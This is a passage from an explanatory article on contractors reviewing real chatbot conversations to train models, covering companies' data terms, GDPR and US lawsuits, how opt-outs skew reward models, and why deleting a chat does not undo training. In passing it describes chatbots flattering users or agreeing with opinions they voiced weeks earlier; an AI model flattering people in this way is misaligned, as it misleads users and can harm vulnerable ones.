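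People can also be recognised without their names. If the only vet in a small town asks for advice about a quarrel with her business partner, anyone who lives there could guess who she is. Reviewers see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include interests, earlier requests and possibly a location. The summary helps them judge the reply, since ChatGPT may be agreeing with an opinion the user expressed weeks ago, but it also makes the user easier to identify.

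Meta's contractors have seen users' names and phone numbers, as Smith reported in 2025. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but allows those working on personalisation to see some.

### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI may train on conversations from Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning the setting off excludes only new conversations from training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

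Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats until 2025. That August, it announced new terms that let users choose whether to allow their chats to be used for training. Existing users saw a notice with the switch for allowing this already on. If they accepted with the switch on, Anthropic could keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
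| Training on consumer chats | On by default, with an opt-out | The user chooses, but the 2025 notice had the switch already on |
| Chats it never trains on | Temporary chats, unless the user saves them | Incognito chats |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the whole conversation |
| Human review to improve models | Yes, unless the user has opted out | Yes, if the user allows training |
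| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default |

Clicking a feedback button can therefore share more than the user intends. Suppose someone who has opted out of training asks ChatGPT about a medical diagnosis, then asks for a soup recipe and gives the recipe a thumbs-up. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the diagnosis. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation when a user clicks either button.

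OpenAI's opt-out has other gaps. Codex, its coding agent, has a separate setting for training on additional material from the user's coding environment. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has opted out, and says this helps it prevent misuse. Business customers can choose to share data from particular projects or from the whole organisation.

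Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. In 2025, its privacy notice allowed it to keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on EU users' conversations with Meta AI and on adults' public posts, and offered users a form they could use to object.

### Did users know?

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page. The Chinese report *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (凤凰网, 2026) states that OpenAI then updated the page without mentioning human review.

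However, OpenAI does disclose on its help page about consumer data that authorised staff and service providers may read chats to improve models, unless the user has opted out. It also advises people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. OpenAI had published the same explanation by June 2026, three months before 404 Media's report.

OpenAI's two pages about the training setting, as they stood in August and November 2026, didn't mention human readers. Someone could read both and decide that helping to improve a model was harmless, without learning that a stranger might read the conversation.

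### The case for and against human review

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that the project did not involve a security breach. Human rating is a standard part of training language models, but the programme's size and its use of real chats are new. Human reviewers also protect users in ways that other methods may not. They can reject a flattering answer that the user liked, and developers need human judgements to check whether automated graders work. Real conversations also reveal faults that invented prompts miss, as Meta found when the public used BlenderBot.

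The main objection is that many users haven't knowingly agreed to this. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or friend, and sometimes ask it to keep their secrets. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Also, if a contractor recognises someone's secret, a better chatbot does little for that person.

A developer could ask for volunteers, so the need for human judgement doesn't by itself justify including people by default. If 1% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users agreed, OpenAI would have more than nine million volunteers, far more than its reviewers could handle. But volunteers might differ from other users. People in a mental health crisis may be especially unlikely to share their conversations, yet flattery could do them the most harm. A developer could rely on volunteers for questions of tone and use privacy-preserving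 summaries like Clio's to study sensitive topics, although human reviewers would then see fewer of the most serious failures.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, but it requires a clear action by the user, so a setting that is on by default doesn't count. Developers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which can justify using data without consent.

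The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. The developer must be pursuing a lawful and clearly defined interest, must need the personal data for it, and must show that people's rights don't outweigh it. The last requirement depends partly on what people reasonably expect and on safeguards such as opt-outs. The lawfulness of the practice could therefore depend partly on whether ChatGPT users expected people to read their conversations.

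National regulators have to apply the opinion case by case, and it does not itself approve or forbid any company's training. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest. The ruling is a weak guide to chatbot conversations, because people who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write.

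Constantin argues that a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, settles who must tell users about human review. An EU banking authority had passed people's comments to a consultancy with codes in place of their names. The court held that the authority's duty to inform people applied when it collected their data, whether or not the consultancy could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can't avoid the duty by hiding usernames from contractors. But OpenAI may still have complied with the law if its privacy information, including the mention of service providers, was clear enough.

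Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, €9 million of it for using personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

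Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports on a further proposed class action, filed in October, that accuses OpenAI of collecting sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day, but many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The class actions could test whether a default setting and a help page amount to consent under American law, but the complaints are only allegations.

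### How opt-outs change the reward model

When some users opt out and businesses are excluded, the remaining conversations may no longer represent everyone who uses the model. As an invented example, suppose 70% of a chatbot's conversations are personal and 30% are for work. Users prefer a chatty answer to a terse one in 60% of personal comparisons but only 20% of work comparisons. Overall, the chatty answer wins

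0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%.

Now suppose two thirds of the work conversations come from business accounts, which the developer excludes. Of every 100 conversations, 80 remain, and only ten of these are for work. The chatty answer now wins

0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 55%.

A reward model that can't distinguish work from personal conversations would go from penalising chattiness by 0.08 points to rewarding it by 0.20. The trained policy would then be chatty 88% of the time instead of 31%, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model that is chatty half the time. Business customers would also use this model, although their preferences did not influence it.

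The developer can partly correct this by weighting each group according to its share of all conversations, as statisticians do with topics in user feedback. Each remaining work conversation would count 0.30 / 0.125 = 2.4 times, and each personal one 0.70 / 0.875 = 0.8 times. The chatty answer would again win 48%. But this assumes that the remaining work conversations resemble the excluded ones, and a freelance designer with a personal account may want different answers than a bank's legal department does. Weighting also can't represent a group that contributes no data.

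If annotators judge the answers, exclusions change which prompts they see, but the standards still come from their guidelines. The reward model might learn little about reviewing contracts, for example, and the developer could commission curated prompts to fill the gap.

People who opt out can still enter the training data through the feedback buttons. If such a person has 200 conversations and rates answers in two, OpenAI may train on only those two, which are likely to be unusually good or bad. This adds to the bias that already exists because few users leave feedback. The replay tests that OpenAI runs before a release also exclude people who opt out, as well as business customers, so the tests could miss faults that mainly affect those groups.

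### What remains after a user deletes a conversation

OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep them longer for security or legal reasons, and it may keep copies that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. For part of 2025, a court order in The New York Times' lawsuit required the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

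Deleting a conversation doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's parameters, and later steps build on the result, so the model contains no separate record of the conversation that the developer could erase. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a chat on 10 March, and the user deletes it on 20 March. Even if the developer erases every copy of the chat by 19 April, the reward model will still score answers exactly as before.

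The next round may remove some of this influence, because a new reward model trained from scratch without the conversation won't learn from it directly. But if a de-identified copy remains in the pool of old comparisons, each new reward model will train on it again. Some influence can also persist if the developer starts from the previous round's policy or trains on conversations that policy helped to write.

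One comparison among hundreds of thousands usually has very little effect on a reward model. A greater privacy risk is that a model may memorise personal details and repeat them. A reward model can't repeat them because it outputs only a score, but a policy can. In rejection sampling, for example, the policy trains on complete replies, which may include a name or an illness from the user's message. Removing such details before training is therefore more effective than deleting the conversation afterwards.

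The surest way to remove a conversation's influence is to retrain every affected model without it. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts. If a developer has retrained a chatbot over many rounds, a similar order might also have to cover later models trained on the same data or built from the earlier ones.
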